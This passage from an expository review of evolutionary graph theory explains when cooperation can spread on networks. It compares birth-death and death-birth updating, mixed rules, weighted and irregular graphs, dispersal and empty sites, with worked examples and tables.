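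The example above goes the other way, from an apparently selfish act to an altruistic one, which is possible because the helper shares in the benefit. The choice of definition doesn't change which behaviour spreads. In Taylor's patch model, a female who gives up more fecundity than she gets back is at a disadvantage under either definition.

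## Why cooperation can succeed when death comes before birth

The row of five cooperators on the ring of ten tends to grow under death-birth updating, whereas it tended to shrink under birth-death updating. With b = 5, c = 1 and δ = 0.1 as before, consider the death of a defector beside the row. Two players compete for its site: the end cooperator, which earns 1.5, and the next defector along, which has no cooperating neighbours and earns 0. The cooperator wins with probability 53.5 per cent. If the end cooperator dies instead, the defector beside it, which earns 2.5, competes with the second cooperator in the row, which earns 4. The defector wins with probability 47.2 per cent. Over all possible deaths, cooperators gain a site in one step with probability 10.7 per cent and lose one with probability 9.4 per cent, compared with 9.6 and 10.4 per cent under birth-death updating.

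Under death-birth updating, the end cooperator and the defector beside it never compete with each other, because one has to die before the other can take its site. Zukewich and colleagues point out that each player dies with probability 1/N in every step, regardless of its own or its neighbours' payoffs, so helping doesn't raise a cooperator's own mortality the way it does under birth-death updating.

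### The rule b/c > k

The rivals for an empty site are all neighbours of that site, so they are two steps apart on the network. Compare a cooperator and a defector competing for the same site. Both had the player that died as a neighbour, and both received the same from it. That leaves k − 1 other neighbours each, and among these the cooperator has on average one more cooperator than the defector has, as Ohtsuki and colleagues found by pair approximation. With averaged payoffs, one more cooperating neighbour is worth b/k. The cooperator pays c, so it has the higher payoff if b/k > c, or

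b/c > k.

Under birth-death updating the defector had the cooperator itself as a neighbour, which cancelled this advantage.

Ohtsuki and colleagues tested the rule by simulation on rings, lattices, random networks and networks with a few highly connected sites, each with 100 or 500 players. Each run began with one cooperator at a random site and continued until one type had taken over. They used a million runs for each estimate of the fixation probability. In both the approximation and the simulations, a lone cooperator was more likely to take over than a neutral mutant when b/c was greater than about k. Ohtsuki and colleagues expected some discrepancy between the approximation and the simulations on networks with loops.

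*Effects of sampling interaction partners and competitors in evolutionary games* (Hauert and Miękisz, 2018) explains the difference between the rules by whether competitors also play the game with each other. In an infinite unstructured population where they do not, a cooperator's disadvantage is c. If one of each player's k partners is always its current competitor, the disadvantage rises to c + b/k, because part of every cooperator's help goes to the player it is competing with. For k = 4, b = 5 and c = 1, the disadvantage is 2.25 instead of 1. Competitors are always neighbours under birth-death updating, but tend not to be under death-birth updating.

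This explains most but not all of the difference. On a triangular lattice, many of the rivals for an empty site are each other's neighbours, but the threshold in a large population is still k. The reason depends on how closely the helper is related to the players who lose places.

### The threshold in a finite population

Taylor and colleagues answered this with the same count of births they used for birth-death updating. In the birth-death case, every player except the helper was one birth further from the helper than the average of that player's neighbours. Under death-birth updating, the losses fall on the neighbours of the recipient's neighbours, so reaching them takes two steps from the recipient.

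The first step lowers the average distance from the helper by one birth, and the second usually does the same. With probability 1/k, however, the first step ends at the helper's site. The helper is zero births from itself, and its neighbours are N − 1 births from it on average, so a second step from there raises the distance by N − 1 instead of lowering it by one, a difference of N. On average, the players two steps from the recipient are therefore N/k − 2 births further from the helper than the recipient is.

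In a large population this number is positive, and a gift then moves offspring to a closer relative from more distant ones. The cost works against the helper as before. It spares players two steps from the helper, who are on average N − 2 births away. The score is now

b(N/k − 2) − c(N − 2).

On the ring of ten, the recipient is 9 births from the helper. Half of the recipient's extra offspring take sites it would have won anyway, so the distance for these is also 9. A quarter displace offspring of the helper's other neighbour, who is 9 births from the helper, and a quarter displace offspring of the player three sites from the helper, who is 21 births away. The average distance is 12, 3 more than the recipient's own. With b = 5 and c = 1, the score is 5 × 3 − 8 = 7, compared with −14 under birth-death updating. For δ = 0.01, a lone cooperator takes over with probability 10.3 per cent and a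 lone defector with probability 9.7 per cent.

The table shows how one cooperator's behaviour changes the expected number of descendants of the players around it, again without the common factor δ.

| Player | Birth-death | Death-birth |
|---|---|---|
| The helper | −3.5 | −0.5 |
| Each immediate neighbour | +3 | +0.625 |
| Each player two sites away | −1.25 | +0.25 |
| Each player three sites away | 0 | −0.625 |

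Under death-birth updating, helping has smaller effects on the helper and on players one or two sites away, and the largest losses shift outwards to players three sites away. The helper no longer loses any sites beyond those it loses through the cost c.

The score is positive if

b/c > k(N − 2)/(N − 2k),

provided that N is greater than 2k. For N much larger than k this is close to Ohtsuki and colleagues' rule. Taylor and colleagues give the example of two rings of 18 players, with each player also linked to one player in the other ring. Here N = 36 and k = 3, and the threshold is 3.4. If the rings have only five players each, the threshold rises to 6. On a wrapped ten-by-ten lattice with four neighbours per player it is 4.26.

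They tested the formula by simulation on networks with three neighbours per player and between 6 and 20 players. They set c at 0.1, varied b/c from 1 to 10 and ran each case 10,000 times from a single cooperator. They recorded whether the 95 per cent confidence interval for the fixation probability lay above 1/N, lay below it or included it. The formula predicts a b/c threshold of 9 for eight players, 3.86 for twenty and none for six. The formula separated the cases accurately, even though benefits of up to 1 are large compared with a baseline fecundity of 1.

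If k is more than half of N, a larger benefit lowers the score, as it does under birth-death updating. This includes the unstructured population, where k = N − 1 and the death-birth score is the birth-death score multiplied by (N − 2)/(N − 1). According to Zukewich and colleagues, death-birth selection is slightly weaker in this case because a player with a high payoff may die before it can reproduce.

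Under death-birth updating, the effect of help also depends on who receives it. If each cooperator gives all its help to one player, the term 1/k in the score becomes the probability that the helper's next offspring would land on that player's site. On the ring of ten, this probability is 1/2 for a neighbour, so a gift to a neighbour contributes 3b. It is zero for the player on the opposite side, so a gift to that player contributes −2b. Under birth-death updating, both gifts contribute −b. A cooperator should therefore help the players whose sites its own offspring are likely to take.

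### Circles of compensation

Grafen and Archetti, in *Natural selection of altruism in inelastic viscous homogeneous populations*, describe these differences in terms of "circles of compensation". In a population of fixed size, other players must lose whatever a recipient gains. These losses may fall on the recipient's 1-circle, the players who might have supplied its parent. On a regular graph these are its neighbours. The 2-circle consists of the players on sites where the recipient's grandparent might have lived, weighted by how likely each site is. These are the neighbours' neighbours, including the recipient itself.

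Each rule for replacing players has a balancing circle, a set of players around a given player. If the losses from competition fall on this circle, the effects of relatedness and competition cancel, and the network doesn't affect which type selection favours. If the losses fall further out, help to neighbours can spread, and if they fall closer in, selection can favour harming neighbours.

When players die one at a time, the balancing circle is the 1-circle. When all adults die together, as in Taylor's model of annual plants, it is the 2-circle. If each adult survives a step with probability q, a share 2q/(1 + q) of the losses falls in the 1-circle and the rest in the 2-circle. For q = 0.5, two-thirds of the losses fall in the 1-circle.

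| How players are replaced | What help improves | Where the losses fall | Where they would balance | Can help to neighbours spread? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time, birth-death | Fecundity | 1-circle | 1-circle | No |
| One at a time, death-birth | Fecundity | 2-circle | 1-circle | Yes, if b/c is high enough |
| All adults die together | Fecundity | 2-circle | 2-circle | No |
| Some adults survive each step | Fecundity | 2-circle | Between the two | Yes, if b/c is high enough |
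| Some adults survive each step | Survival | 1-circle | Between the two | No, but harm to neighbours can |

The last three rows account for results that Taylor and Andrew Irwin published in 2000 and 2001 without a clear biological explanation. They found that altruism evolves more easily when generations overlap, and more easily when help increases fecundity rather than survival. An adult that survives keeps its site from its neighbours' offspring, so the losses fall one step away, whereas an adult with more offspring competes for other players' empty sites, so the losses fall two steps away.

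On a very large square lattice, the threshold for help with fecundity rises as generations overlap less. It is 4 if players die one at a time, about 4.2 if nine-tenths of the adults survive each step, and about 5.3 if half do. It rises without limit as survival approaches zero.

### Which step payoffs affect

The two rules are named for the order of birth and death, but Grafen and Archetti doubted that the order alone could have any biological significance. They tested this by building versions of the rules in which a low payoff makes a player more likely to die.

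Both rules pick one player from the whole population and then one of its neighbours. Payoffs can affect either choice. Allen and colleagues compare the four possible combinations.

| First choice, from the whole population | Second choice, among neighbours | Competitors are | Threshold in a large population |
|---|---|---|---|
| A parent, by payoff | A random neighbour dies | One step apart | None |
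| A death, likelier at low payoff | A random neighbour reproduces | One step apart | None |
| A random death | A neighbour reproduces, by payoff | Two steps apart | b/c > k |
| A random parent | A neighbour dies, likelier at low payoff | Two steps apart | b/c > k |

The top row is ordinary birth-death updating and the third is ordinary death-birth updating. In the second row, cooperation does no better than in the top row even though death comes first, because a player reproduces only when a neighbour dies, and a neighbour that has received help is less likely to die. In the bottom row, cooperation can succeed even though birth comes first, because the neighbours of a random parent compete to avoid replacement by its offspring, and these neighbours are two steps from one another.

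On a regular graph, cooperation can therefore succeed if payoffs affect only the local choice, but not if they affect only the choice from the whole population. Even when payoffs affect the choice of parent from the whole population, the extra offspring take sites from the parent's immediate neighbours, so they still cause the local competition that is thought to harm cooperators.

Allen and colleagues express the difference as a comparison of payoffs. In the top two rows, the number of cooperators tends to rise if cooperators earn more, on average, than the players one step away. In the bottom two rows, the comparison is with players two steps away. For the five cooperators on the ring of ten, the payoff differences add up to −1 in the first comparison and +1.5 in the second. In the second, the middle cooperator is ahead by 1.25 and the two next to it by 0.375 each, while the two at the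 ends are behind by 0.25 each.

Payoffs could also affect both who reproduces and who dies. Grafen and Archetti found that altruism can still evolve in this case, but the condition is roughly twice as strict. It is the same whether birth or death comes first. Adding the birth-death and death-birth scores gives the same result, a threshold of b/c > 2k in a large population.

### Helping a neighbour to survive

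So far b and c have mostly been changes in fecundity. Taylor, in *Birth–death symmetry in the evolution of a social trait*, considers help that makes the recipient less likely to die, and finds that under birth-death updating it has the same effect as help with fecundity under death-birth updating. Likewise, help with survival under death-birth updating has the same effect as help with fecundity under birth-death updating.

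When a cooperator protects its neighbour under birth-death updating, parents still produce offspring at the same rate. An offspring that would have replaced the protected player therefore replaces another of its parent's neighbours, who is two steps from the protected player. Help with survival thus harms less closely related players than help with fecundity does, so it can spread.

The benefit and the cost need not be of the same kind. Taylor gives the example of bringing food to a neighbour, which raises her fecundity. The helper might take the food from her own supply and have fewer offspring, or make an extra foraging trip and risk her life. On the ring of ten under birth-death updating, with b and c measured on the same scale, the possibilities are:

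| Benefit to the neighbour | Cost to the helper | Score | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fecundity | Fecundity | −b − 9c | Never |
| Fecundity | Survival | −b − 8c | Never |
| Survival | Fecundity | 3b − 9c | b/c > 3 |
| Survival | Survival | 3b − 8c | b/c > 2.67 |

Whether cooperation can succeed depends on the kind of benefit and hardly at all on the kind of cost. Under death-birth updating, the table would be the same with "fecundity" and "survival" swapped throughout.

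Applying this to a real species requires knowing what Taylor calls the driver of its life history. A species is closer to birth-death updating if adults die mainly because young individuals push them out, and closer to death-birth updating if the young can establish themselves only after an adult has died. Taylor expects most populations to have some of both.

### Mixing the two rules

Zukewich and colleagues modelled such a mixture. Each step follows death-birth updating with probability p and birth-death updating otherwise. For the donation game on a large regular graph, they found that selection favours cooperation if

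b/c > k/p.

With k = 4, the threshold is 4 if every step is death-birth, 8 if half are, and 40 if a tenth are. It disappears only when no steps are death-birth (p = 0).

The two scores also give this result. Without selection, both rules are the same process on a regular graph, so under weak selection the score of a mixture is the average of their scores, weighted by how often each is used. On the ring of ten with b = 5 and c = 1, this average is 7p − 14(1 − p), which is positive if p is more than two-thirds.

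In a finite population, the average also shows that a very small p is not enough for cooperation to succeed. A larger benefit b raises the score only if p is greater than k/(N − k), which is 25 per cent on the ring of ten and about 4 per cent on the ten-by-ten lattice. Below that value, no b is large enough. Zukewich and colleagues' conclusion that only pure birth-death updating gives a qualitatively different outcome therefore holds only in the limit of a large population.

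The same reasoning explains the condition b/c > k + 2 that Ohtsuki and colleagues found for imitation updating, in which a random player either keeps its own type or copies a neighbour, with probabilities proportional to their payoffs. This threshold is slightly higher than the one for death-birth updating. They attribute the increase to defectors at the edge of a cluster, which earn more than the cooperators there and are therefore less likely to change type. The player who might change competes with its neighbours, one step away, and those neighbours compete with each other, two steps apart. Weighting the two kinds of competition by how often they occur gives the same condition as a mixture with p = k/(k + 2), for which k/p = k + 2.

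Zukewich and colleagues also simulated other social dilemmas on a square lattice, including games in which two contributions together are worth either more or less than twice one contribution. For every mixture and dilemma they considered, weak selection favoured cooperation on the network whenever it did so in an unstructured population.

### How special pure birth-death updating is

Zukewich and colleagues call pure birth-death updating a critical point and warn that results based on it may not hold if the rule changes slightly. Natural populations don't follow a strict sequence of one birth and then one death, so the exact cancellation might be just a product of the model.

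Two papers from 2025 support part of this criticism, although neither studies cooperation. *Understanding the rift between update rules in Evolutionary Graph Theory* (Dew and Overton, 2025) uses a model in which births and deaths happen at separate rates in continuous time. The occupant of a site can be replaced in two ways. An offspring may land on the site and displace the occupant, which corresponds to a birth-death step. Or the occupant may die of natural causes, after which its neighbours compete for the site, which corresponds to a death-birth step. If offspring can always establish themselves on occupied sites, the process is pure birth-death only when the natural death rate is zero. As that rate increases, the process approaches death-birth updating.

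Few populations can follow pure birth-death updating, because it would mean that individuals die only when offspring displace them, never from age, accident or disease alone.

Dew and Overton applied the model to a star, which has one central player, with mutants whose fecundity doesn't depend on their neighbours. Compared with an unstructured population, a star makes an advantageous mutant more likely to take over under birth-death updating and less likely under death-birth updating. In large populations of N players, the switch from the first effect to the second occurs at a natural death rate below about 1/√N. With 10,000 players, a rate of 0.01 would be enough, relative to a typical birth rate of about 1. A small amount of natural death can therefore reverse a birth-death result, at least on a star.

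Brewster, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Mixed updating in structured populations*, study the same mixture as Zukewich and colleagues, for neutral mutants and for mutants with a fixed advantage or disadvantage. They prove that on a regular graph a neutral mutant takes over with probability 1/N, whatever the mixture and wherever the mutant starts. With selection, the mixture does matter. Their formulas for a ring imply that, among ten players, a mutant with 0.9 times the normal fecundity takes over with probability 6.3 per cent under death-birth updating, compared with the 5.9 per cent given earlier for birth-death updating and for an unstructured population. So the agreement between regular graphs and unstructured populations does not hold for these mutants either, though the difference is only slight in this case.

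The change in the condition for cooperation near p = 0 is less abrupt than the formula k/p suggests. The condition is equivalent to c/b < p/k, so the limit on the cost of cooperation per unit of benefit falls steadily to zero as p does. On a large square lattice where one replacement in ten follows a natural death, cooperation succeeds only if c is less than 2.5 per cent of b. If the true ratio is higher, as it may well be for many kinds of help, a biologist who assumed pure birth-death updating would still correctly predict that cooperation fails.

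Pure death-birth updating is just as much of an idealisation, since it assumes that offspring never displace a living adult and that adults die one at a time. If all adults die together, as annual plants do, the benefit cancels again.

The value of p therefore matters more than whether it is exactly zero, but it is hard to measure. Brewster and colleagues regard estimating it for a real population as speculative. Researchers would need to measure how often, or how quickly, mutants take over in a population whose network is already known, and even then more than one value of p might fit the data.

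## What unequal contacts change

Cooperation can succeed when some players have much more contact than others, even if every replacement follows the birth-death rule. The total contact weight then differs between sites, so the network is not isothermal, and some players keep their sites far longer than others.

Maciejewski, Fu and Hauert (2014), in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics in Populations with Heterogenous Structures*, consider a path of three sites joined by two equal contacts. The players at the ends can place offspring only in the middle, while the middle player divides its offspring between the ends. Without selection, a newborn takes the middle site with probability 2/3 in each step, and each end site with probability 1/6. An end player therefore keeps its site four times as long on average. It is also twice as likely as the middle player to become the ancestor of the whole population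 (2/5 compared with 1/5). In general, this probability is inversely proportional to the total contact weight at a player's site.

The proof for isothermal networks fails here in two places. First, the number of cooperators no longer measures how close they are to taking over, because one cooperator at an end of this path counts as much as two in the middle. Second, lines of descent traced backwards spend more time at some sites than at others, so the average coalescence times of N − 1 and N − 2 no longer hold.

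Allen and colleagues left open in 2019 whether any weighted graph could make birth-death updating support cooperation. In *Intriguing effects of selection intensity on the evolution of prosocial behaviors*, McAvoy, Rao and Hauert (2021) reported a general belief that no graph could do so under weak selection. Chowdhury proved in September 2026 that a great many graphs can.

In Chowdhury's model, a contact has the same weight for both players. All players have the same opportunity to reproduce, and each divides its offspring among its contacts in proportion to their weights. A player's payoff is an average over its contacts, using the same weights.

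### Why close-knit pairs are not enough

One might try to protect cooperators by giving them close partners and only weak contacts with everyone else. Suppose ten players stand in a ring in which strong and weak contacts alternate, forming five close pairs. With b = 5 and c = 1, two cooperators in a pair earn about 4 each, while two defectors earn about 0. Cooperating pairs therefore send more offspring to defecting pairs than they receive from them.

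But a cooperating offspring that arrives in a defecting pair has a defector as its partner. It earns −1 and its partner earns 5, and one of them will soon replace the other. The cooperators' advantage of 4 between pairs is followed by a disadvantage of 6 within the pair, for a total of −2. In symbols, the total is (b − c) − (b + c) = −2c, so the benefit b cancels.

The very first cooperator has to win such a contest too, at a disadvantage of 6, before its descendants can take over the other four pairs at −2 each. The total is −6 − 8 = −14, the same score as on a ring with equal contacts. It has to be, because every site on this ring has the same total weight. (Under death-birth updating, the partner of a player that dies almost always fills the vacancy, whatever its payoff, so weakly linked pairs are very good for cooperation.)

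### Two groups on a six-site path

Cooperators could benefit from living in groups if a founder could convert its group without first winning an even contest against a defector. Chowdhury achieves this on a path of six sites, numbered 1 to 6, whose five successive contacts have weights 1,000,000, 100, 1, 100 and 1,000,000. The last column of the table shows the payoffs when players 1 to 3 cooperate and players 4 to 6 defect, again with b = 5 and c = 1.

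| Site | Where its offspring go | How long an occupant lasts on average | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All to site 2 | 6 steps | 4 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,001 to site 3, the rest to site 1 | 3 steps | 4 |
| 3 | 1 in 101 to site 4, the rest to site 2 | 600 steps | 3.95 |
| 4 | 1 in 101 to site 3, the rest to site 5 | 600 steps | 0.05 |
| 5 | 1 in 10,001 to site 4, the rest to site 6 | 3 steps | 0 |
| 6 | All to site 5 | 6 steps | 0 |

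Chowdhury calls sites 3 and 4 "pins" and the others their "followers". The contact between sites 2 and 3 has the same weight in both directions, but it makes up nearly all of player 3's contacts and only a tiny part of player 2's, because player 2 has a far stronger contact with player 1. Player 3 therefore places nearly all its offspring on site 2, while player 2 almost never places one on site 3.

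A lone cooperator that appears on site 3 earns −1 at first and reproduces slightly less often than the others, but its neighbours are very unlikely to replace it soon. Its offspring keep arriving on site 2, and their offspring spread to site 1. Without selection, sites 1 and 2 both hold cooperators after about 18 steps on average, long before the cooperator on site 3 is likely to be replaced. A lone cooperator that appears on site 1 or 2 almost always disappears, because site 3 then holds a defector whose offspring spread in the same way.

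Once the three cooperators face three defectors, the outcome depends on which pin first places an offspring on the other's site. The cooperating pin is more likely to do this because it earns 3.95, while the defecting pin earns 0.05. The followers of the replaced pin then usually change type too, leaving only one type.

On a ring with equal contacts, the benefit cancelled because a cooperator at the border gave b/2 to its rival. Here the cooperating pin gives only b/101. As the weights become more extreme, the payoffs of the two pins approach b − c and 0, and the score approaches

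b − c.

With b = 5 and c = 1 this is +4, compared with −10 on any regular graph of six players. With the same b and c, and δ = 0.01, a lone cooperator takes over with a probability of about 17.0 per cent and a lone defector with about 16.3 per cent. On the regular graph the probabilities are 15.8 and 17.5 per cent.

Each group needs at least three members. If a pin had only one follower, and that follower had no other contacts, all of the follower's offspring would land on the pin's site.

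### Which networks can favour cooperation

The same construction works on longer paths, where the additional sites become followers of one pin or the other. It also works on any network with at least six sites that contains a path visiting every site once, provided the contacts along this path have suitable weights and all other contacts have very small ones. For any b/c above 1, some set of weights makes weak selection favour cooperation. Rings, wrapped lattices and complete graphs all contain such a path, so with six or more sites each can favour cooperation once its contacts are unequal enough.

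No weights can bring the threshold down to 1 or below. Consider a cooperator and a defector in contact, and let x and y be the shares of their contacts that they have with each other. The cooperator meets a defector at least a share x of the time, so it receives at most b(1 − x). The defector meets a cooperator at least a share y of the time, so it receives at least by. The cooperator's payoff therefore exceeds the defector's by at most

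b(1 − x − y) − c,

which is negative if b is no larger than c. Since this is true at every border between the types, Chowdhury can show that a lone cooperator is then less likely to take over than a lone defector, at any strength of selection for which fecundity stays positive. For the two pins above, x and y are both 1/101, so the cooperator is ahead only if b/c is greater than about 1.02. The network's exact threshold is slightly higher, at 1.064, because the followers are not always of the same type as their pin.

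Tarnita and colleagues show that their coefficient σ, which gives the consequences for other games, equals (t + 1)/(t − 1), where t is the threshold for b/c. A threshold of 1.064 gives a σ of about 32, compared with 0.67 on an isothermal network of six players. Unequal contacts can therefore also favour types that do well among their own kind but badly against others.

### Smaller networks

With fewer than six sites, there isn't room for two separate groups on a path, and cooperation needs a higher b/c. On a ring of four, the best arrangement has two adjacent pins that share the other two sites as followers. When one pin cooperates and the other defects, the border between the types moves among the followers. It has three equally likely positions, and in two of them the follower next to a given pin has that pin's type. The cooperating pin therefore earns 2b/3 − c on average and the defecting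 pin b/3. The difference is b/3 − c, so cooperation needs b/c greater than 3.

A ring of five has three shared followers, and the follower next to each pin has the pin's type five-sixths of the time. The gap is then 2b/3 − c, and the threshold is 3/2. Chowdhury proves that no weights on these rings do better than these values or even quite reach them.

On a path of five sites, one group of three sits beside an unprotected pair. A cooperator that starts at the pin can form a cooperating group of three, but this group must then capture the pair. It has an advantage of b − c in sending offspring there, but loses (b + c)/2 in the contest within the pair, which leaves (b − 3c)/2. On the same scale, a cooperator that starts in the pair has to win that contest twice, once for itself and once against the pin's offspring, and ends up with −2c. When one adds up the effects for all five starting sites,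 each weighted by how likely a neutral founder there is to take over and to fail, the result is proportional to

(b − 3c) − 2c − 2c = b − 7c.

The threshold can therefore approach 7 but never falls below it.

No weights favour cooperation under weak selection on a path of four sites or on any network with three or fewer sites. Of the 21 connected networks with five sites, three can never favour cooperation. For another 14, Chowdhury proves that the lowest threshold weights can approach is 3/2, 2 or 7, depending on the network. For the remaining four, including the complete graph, the lowest threshold lies between 1 and 3/2. Chowdhury conjectures that it is 3/2, and a computer search from 3,000 starting points found nothing lower.

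### How unequal the contacts must be

The limits above require ever larger differences between weights. Chowdhury also calculated exact thresholds for particular weights. In the last column, the first mutant appears in a newborn instead of at a random site.

| Network | Weights in order | Threshold for b/c, random site | Threshold for b/c, newborn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path of six | 1,000; 10; 1; 10; 1,000 | 2.32 | 11.49 |
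| Path of six | 1,000,000; 100; 1; 100; 1,000,000 | 1.06 | 1.25 |
| Ring of four | 1; 40; 64,000; 40 | 3.68 | 6.28 |
| Ring of five | 1; 64; 8,388,608; 8,388,608; 64 | 1.60 | 1.61 |
| Path of five | 6,400; 1; 80; 40,960,000 | 7.80 | None |

If b is three times c, a thousandfold difference between the strongest and the weakest contact is enough to favour cooperation on the path of six. Milder weights than these examples use may also work, but on some networks small differences are not enough. On the complete graph of five players, no benefit is large enough to favour cooperation if the strongest contact is at most 1.75 times as strong as the weakest.

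Larger populations need stronger contrasts between contact weights. On a path of N sites, the threshold is roughly 1 + (N/2 + 3)/q, where q is the weight of the contact between a pin and its nearest follower divided by the weight of the contact between the pins. The threshold exceeds 1 by about 6/q for six sites and 53/q for a hundred, so the longer path needs a q about nine times as large to have the same threshold.

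The construction also assumes that having more contact does not give a player more opportunity to reproduce. Player 2 has ten thousand times as much total contact as player 3, so it rarely places offspring on the sites of its weaker contacts. If players reproduced in proportion to their total contact, players 2 and 3 would place offspring on each other's sites equally often, and the pin would lose its protection. Chowdhury found that a larger benefit then harms cooperation in all five examples. Applying the result to a real population would therefore require knowing whether well-connected individuals also have more offspring.

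### Where mutants arise

A mutation that happens during reproduction appears on the site that the newborn takes over. On an isothermal network, this is equivalent to placing the mutant at random, since newborns arrive at all sites equally often. On the path of six with the more extreme weights, only about one newborn in 300 arrives at a pin, whereas a third of randomly placed mutants do. The other newborn mutants start as followers and nearly always disappear. Mutants of both types are therefore about a hundred times less likely to take over than if they were placed at random.

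This raises the threshold only from 1.06 to 1.25, because nearly all the mutants that succeed still start at a pin. With the milder weights, followers have a better chance of placing an offspring on the pin's site, so contests among followers matter more and the threshold rises from 2.32 to 11.49. Chowdhury proves that on paths of six or more sites, sufficiently extreme weights still bring the threshold arbitrarily close to 1. On the path of five, however, no weights favour cooperation if mutants arise in newborns. Networks of four or five sites can then favour cooperation only if they contain a ring of at least four sites.

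### Irregular networks without weights

If all contacts have equal weight, a site's total is its number of neighbours. Chowdhury cites *Public goods games on any population structure* (Wang and Su, 2026), which reports numerical results for connected networks of this kind with three to eight sites. Weak selection did not make a lone cooperator more likely to take over than a neutral mutant in any of them. But the totals in an eight-site network can differ by a factor of seven at most, compared with about 10,000 in the path of six, so the finding doesn't rule out a large irregular network that favours cooperation without weights.

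Players on a star have very unequal numbers of contacts, but Chowdhury proves that no weights on a star of any size favour cooperation under weak selection with averaged payoffs. Each outer player's only contact is the hub, so no outer player can have its own group of followers.

### Averaging, adding or dividing the payoffs

On an irregular network it matters whether players average their payoffs or add them up, and whether a cooperator gives b to each neighbour or divides a fixed total of b among them. In a star of ten with b = 5 and c = 1, suppose the hub and three of the nine outer players cooperate. Their payoffs are:

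| How payoffs are counted | Hub | Cooperating outer player | Defecting outer player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged over contacts | 0.67 | 4 | 5 |
| Added up, with b and c for each contact | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| Added up, with each cooperator dividing b and paying c once | 14 | −0.44 | 0.56 |

Maciejewski and colleagues studied large stars under pairwise comparison, in which players may copy a neighbour instead of reproducing. They found that weak selection can favour cooperation if players add up their payoffs, but never if they average them. Adding up payoffs mostly helps the hub, which has a lot of influence under pairwise comparison. Without selection, the whole population ends up with the hub's original type half the time, however large the star.

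Under birth-death updating, the hub of a star of ten has only a 1.2 per cent chance of becoming the common ancestor, because the outer players keep replacing it. Players with little total contact, such as the pins, matter most, but adding up payoffs gives them the least weight. On the path of six with the more extreme weights, adding multiplies a pin's payoff by 101 and a follower's by about a million, so the contests among followers outweigh the advantage of the cooperating pin. Chowdhury found that if payoffs add up and mutants appear at random sites, a larger benefit makes cooperation less likely to succeed for all five sets of weights in the earlier table, though other weights might still work.

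When payoffs are added, cooperating and defecting mutants may also tend to arise in different places. When everyone defects, all players have the same fecundity. When everyone cooperates, the players with the most contact earn the most and have the most offspring, so defecting mutants tend to appear among those players' neighbours. On the ring of four in the table, this reverses the result, and cooperation succeeds if b/c exceeds about 1.40. The comparison of ρC with ρD then depends on where each type of mutant starts as well as how well it does from a given site.

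### Stronger selection

McAvoy and colleagues found that cooperation can succeed under birth-death updating even on an unweighted star, if selection is neither weak nor very strong. They calculated exact fixation probabilities for a star of ten with b = 5, c = 1 and fecundity e^(δf). Weak selection opposed cooperation however they counted the payoffs. But when each cooperator divided a fixed benefit among its neighbours, a lone cooperator was more likely to take over than either a neutral mutant or a lone defector over a range of intermediate δ. The same happened when each cooperator gave its whole benefit to one random neighbour.

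The reason is in the last row of the payoff table, where a cooperating hub with three cooperating neighbours earns 14, far more than anyone else. If selection is strong enough, the hub produces most of the offspring, which then fill the outer sites with cooperators. But selection also makes it harder for the population to reach this state. A lone cooperator on the hub earns −1, while each outer player earns 0.56. The lone cooperator's probability of being the next parent is 10 per cent under neutral drift, but only 2.3 per cent if δ = 1 and 0.1 per cent if δ = 3. Cooperation therefore needs selection weak enough for the first few cooperators to appear around the hub by chance, but strong enough for the hub to then produce most of the offspring.

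In a star of 2,000 players, with mutants arising in newborns, a lone cooperator's chance of taking over reached nearly 140 times its neutral value at the best δ. When cooperators instead incurred a cost c and gave a benefit b for each contact, and mutants appeared at random sites, selection opposed cooperation at every δ. In that case, a cooperator at the hub incurs c once for each outer player, and every outer player, including the defectors, receives the full b.

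These stars differ from Chowdhury's networks, where cooperation succeeds under weak selection and, on the path of six, under stronger selection too. As the weights on that path become more extreme, the threshold approaches 1 for any fixed δ that keeps fecundity positive, because the members of each group are nearly always of one type and have no contests among themselves. On the ring of five, selection also acts on the followers that the two pins share. A larger benefit raises the cooperating pin's payoff but also helps defecting followers displace the cooperators next to them. With fecundity 1 + δf and very unequal weights, the threshold rises from 1.5 under weak selection to 2.33 when δc = 0.5, and once δc reaches 0.8, no benefit is large enough for cooperation to succeed.

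## Dispersal, population growth and inheritance that upset the balance

Even when individuals have equal contacts, the cancellation depends on how the population grows, moves and breeds. The proofs so far assume that each extra birth takes a place from someone nearby, that offspring disperse singly and resemble their parents, and that whole groups do not compete. These assumptions often fail in natural populations. Most of the changes below help cooperators, but with frequent mutation, cooperators do worse on a network than they would without one.

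### Room for extra offspring

In the model of annual plants, every site holds one plant each year, so an extra seed can succeed only by displacing another. Taylor also considered sites that may stay empty. The elasticity of a site, e, is the percentage by which its chance of holding a plant rises when the number of seeds competing for it rises by 1 per cent. If e = 0, extra seeds only displace other seeds. If e = 1, this chance rises in proportion to the number of seeds, so extra seeds displace none.

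Elasticity reduces the losses from competition to a share 1 − e of what they were. A gift of b to a plant with relatedness R still gains bR through the recipient, but the matching loss through displaced seeds falls to (1 − e)bR, which leaves ebR. The same reduction applies to the seeds that the helper gives up and the competitors they would have displaced. If R′ is the helper's average relatedness to the parents of those competitors, selection favours helping if

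ebR > c[1 − (1 − e)R′].

If R and R′ are both 0.5 and e = 0, no benefit is large enough to favour cooperation. With the same R and R′, the threshold for b/c is 6 if e = 0.2, 3 if e = 0.5 and 2 if e = 1. When e = 1, the condition is Hamilton's simple rule, bR > c.

Taylor doubted that elasticity could help altruists for long in any one place, because no area can expand forever. To keep benefiting, altruists would have to keep reaching other areas that had just gained room.

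### Empty sites

If empty sites fill at a fixed rate and everyone on a patch competes for them, one female's extra offspring still reduce her neighbours' chances, so empty sites alone do not provide elasticity. *Empty Sites Can Promote Altruistic Behavior* (Alizon and Taylor, 2008) therefore uses a model in which a patch with more offspring fills its empty sites faster.

Each patch has ten sites. Each offspring competing there fills any given empty site at the same rate, however many others are competing, so an extra offspring does not delay the rest. Breeders die at a constant rate, and dispersal evolves in response to crowding. At equilibrium, all offspring stay if five or fewer sites are occupied and leave otherwise.

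Helping then has only one harmful side effect, and it is small. As a patch fills up, the individuals on it can expect fewer descendants, and one on a full patch contributes 75 per cent as much to future generations as one that has a patch to itself. Average relatedness to others on the patch is 0.15, and selection favours helping if c is less than about 0.15 times b, so Hamilton's simple rule is nearly correct. On patches with six or more full sites, the rule is exactly correct because the extra offspring all leave and do not add to the crowding at home.

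Alizon and Taylor compare this with a model by Killingback and colleagues in which whole groups grow and shrink while competition for space extends over the whole population. With an average group size of five and one offspring in ten dispersing, relatedness is about 0.4, and selection favours helping if c is below about 0.4b.

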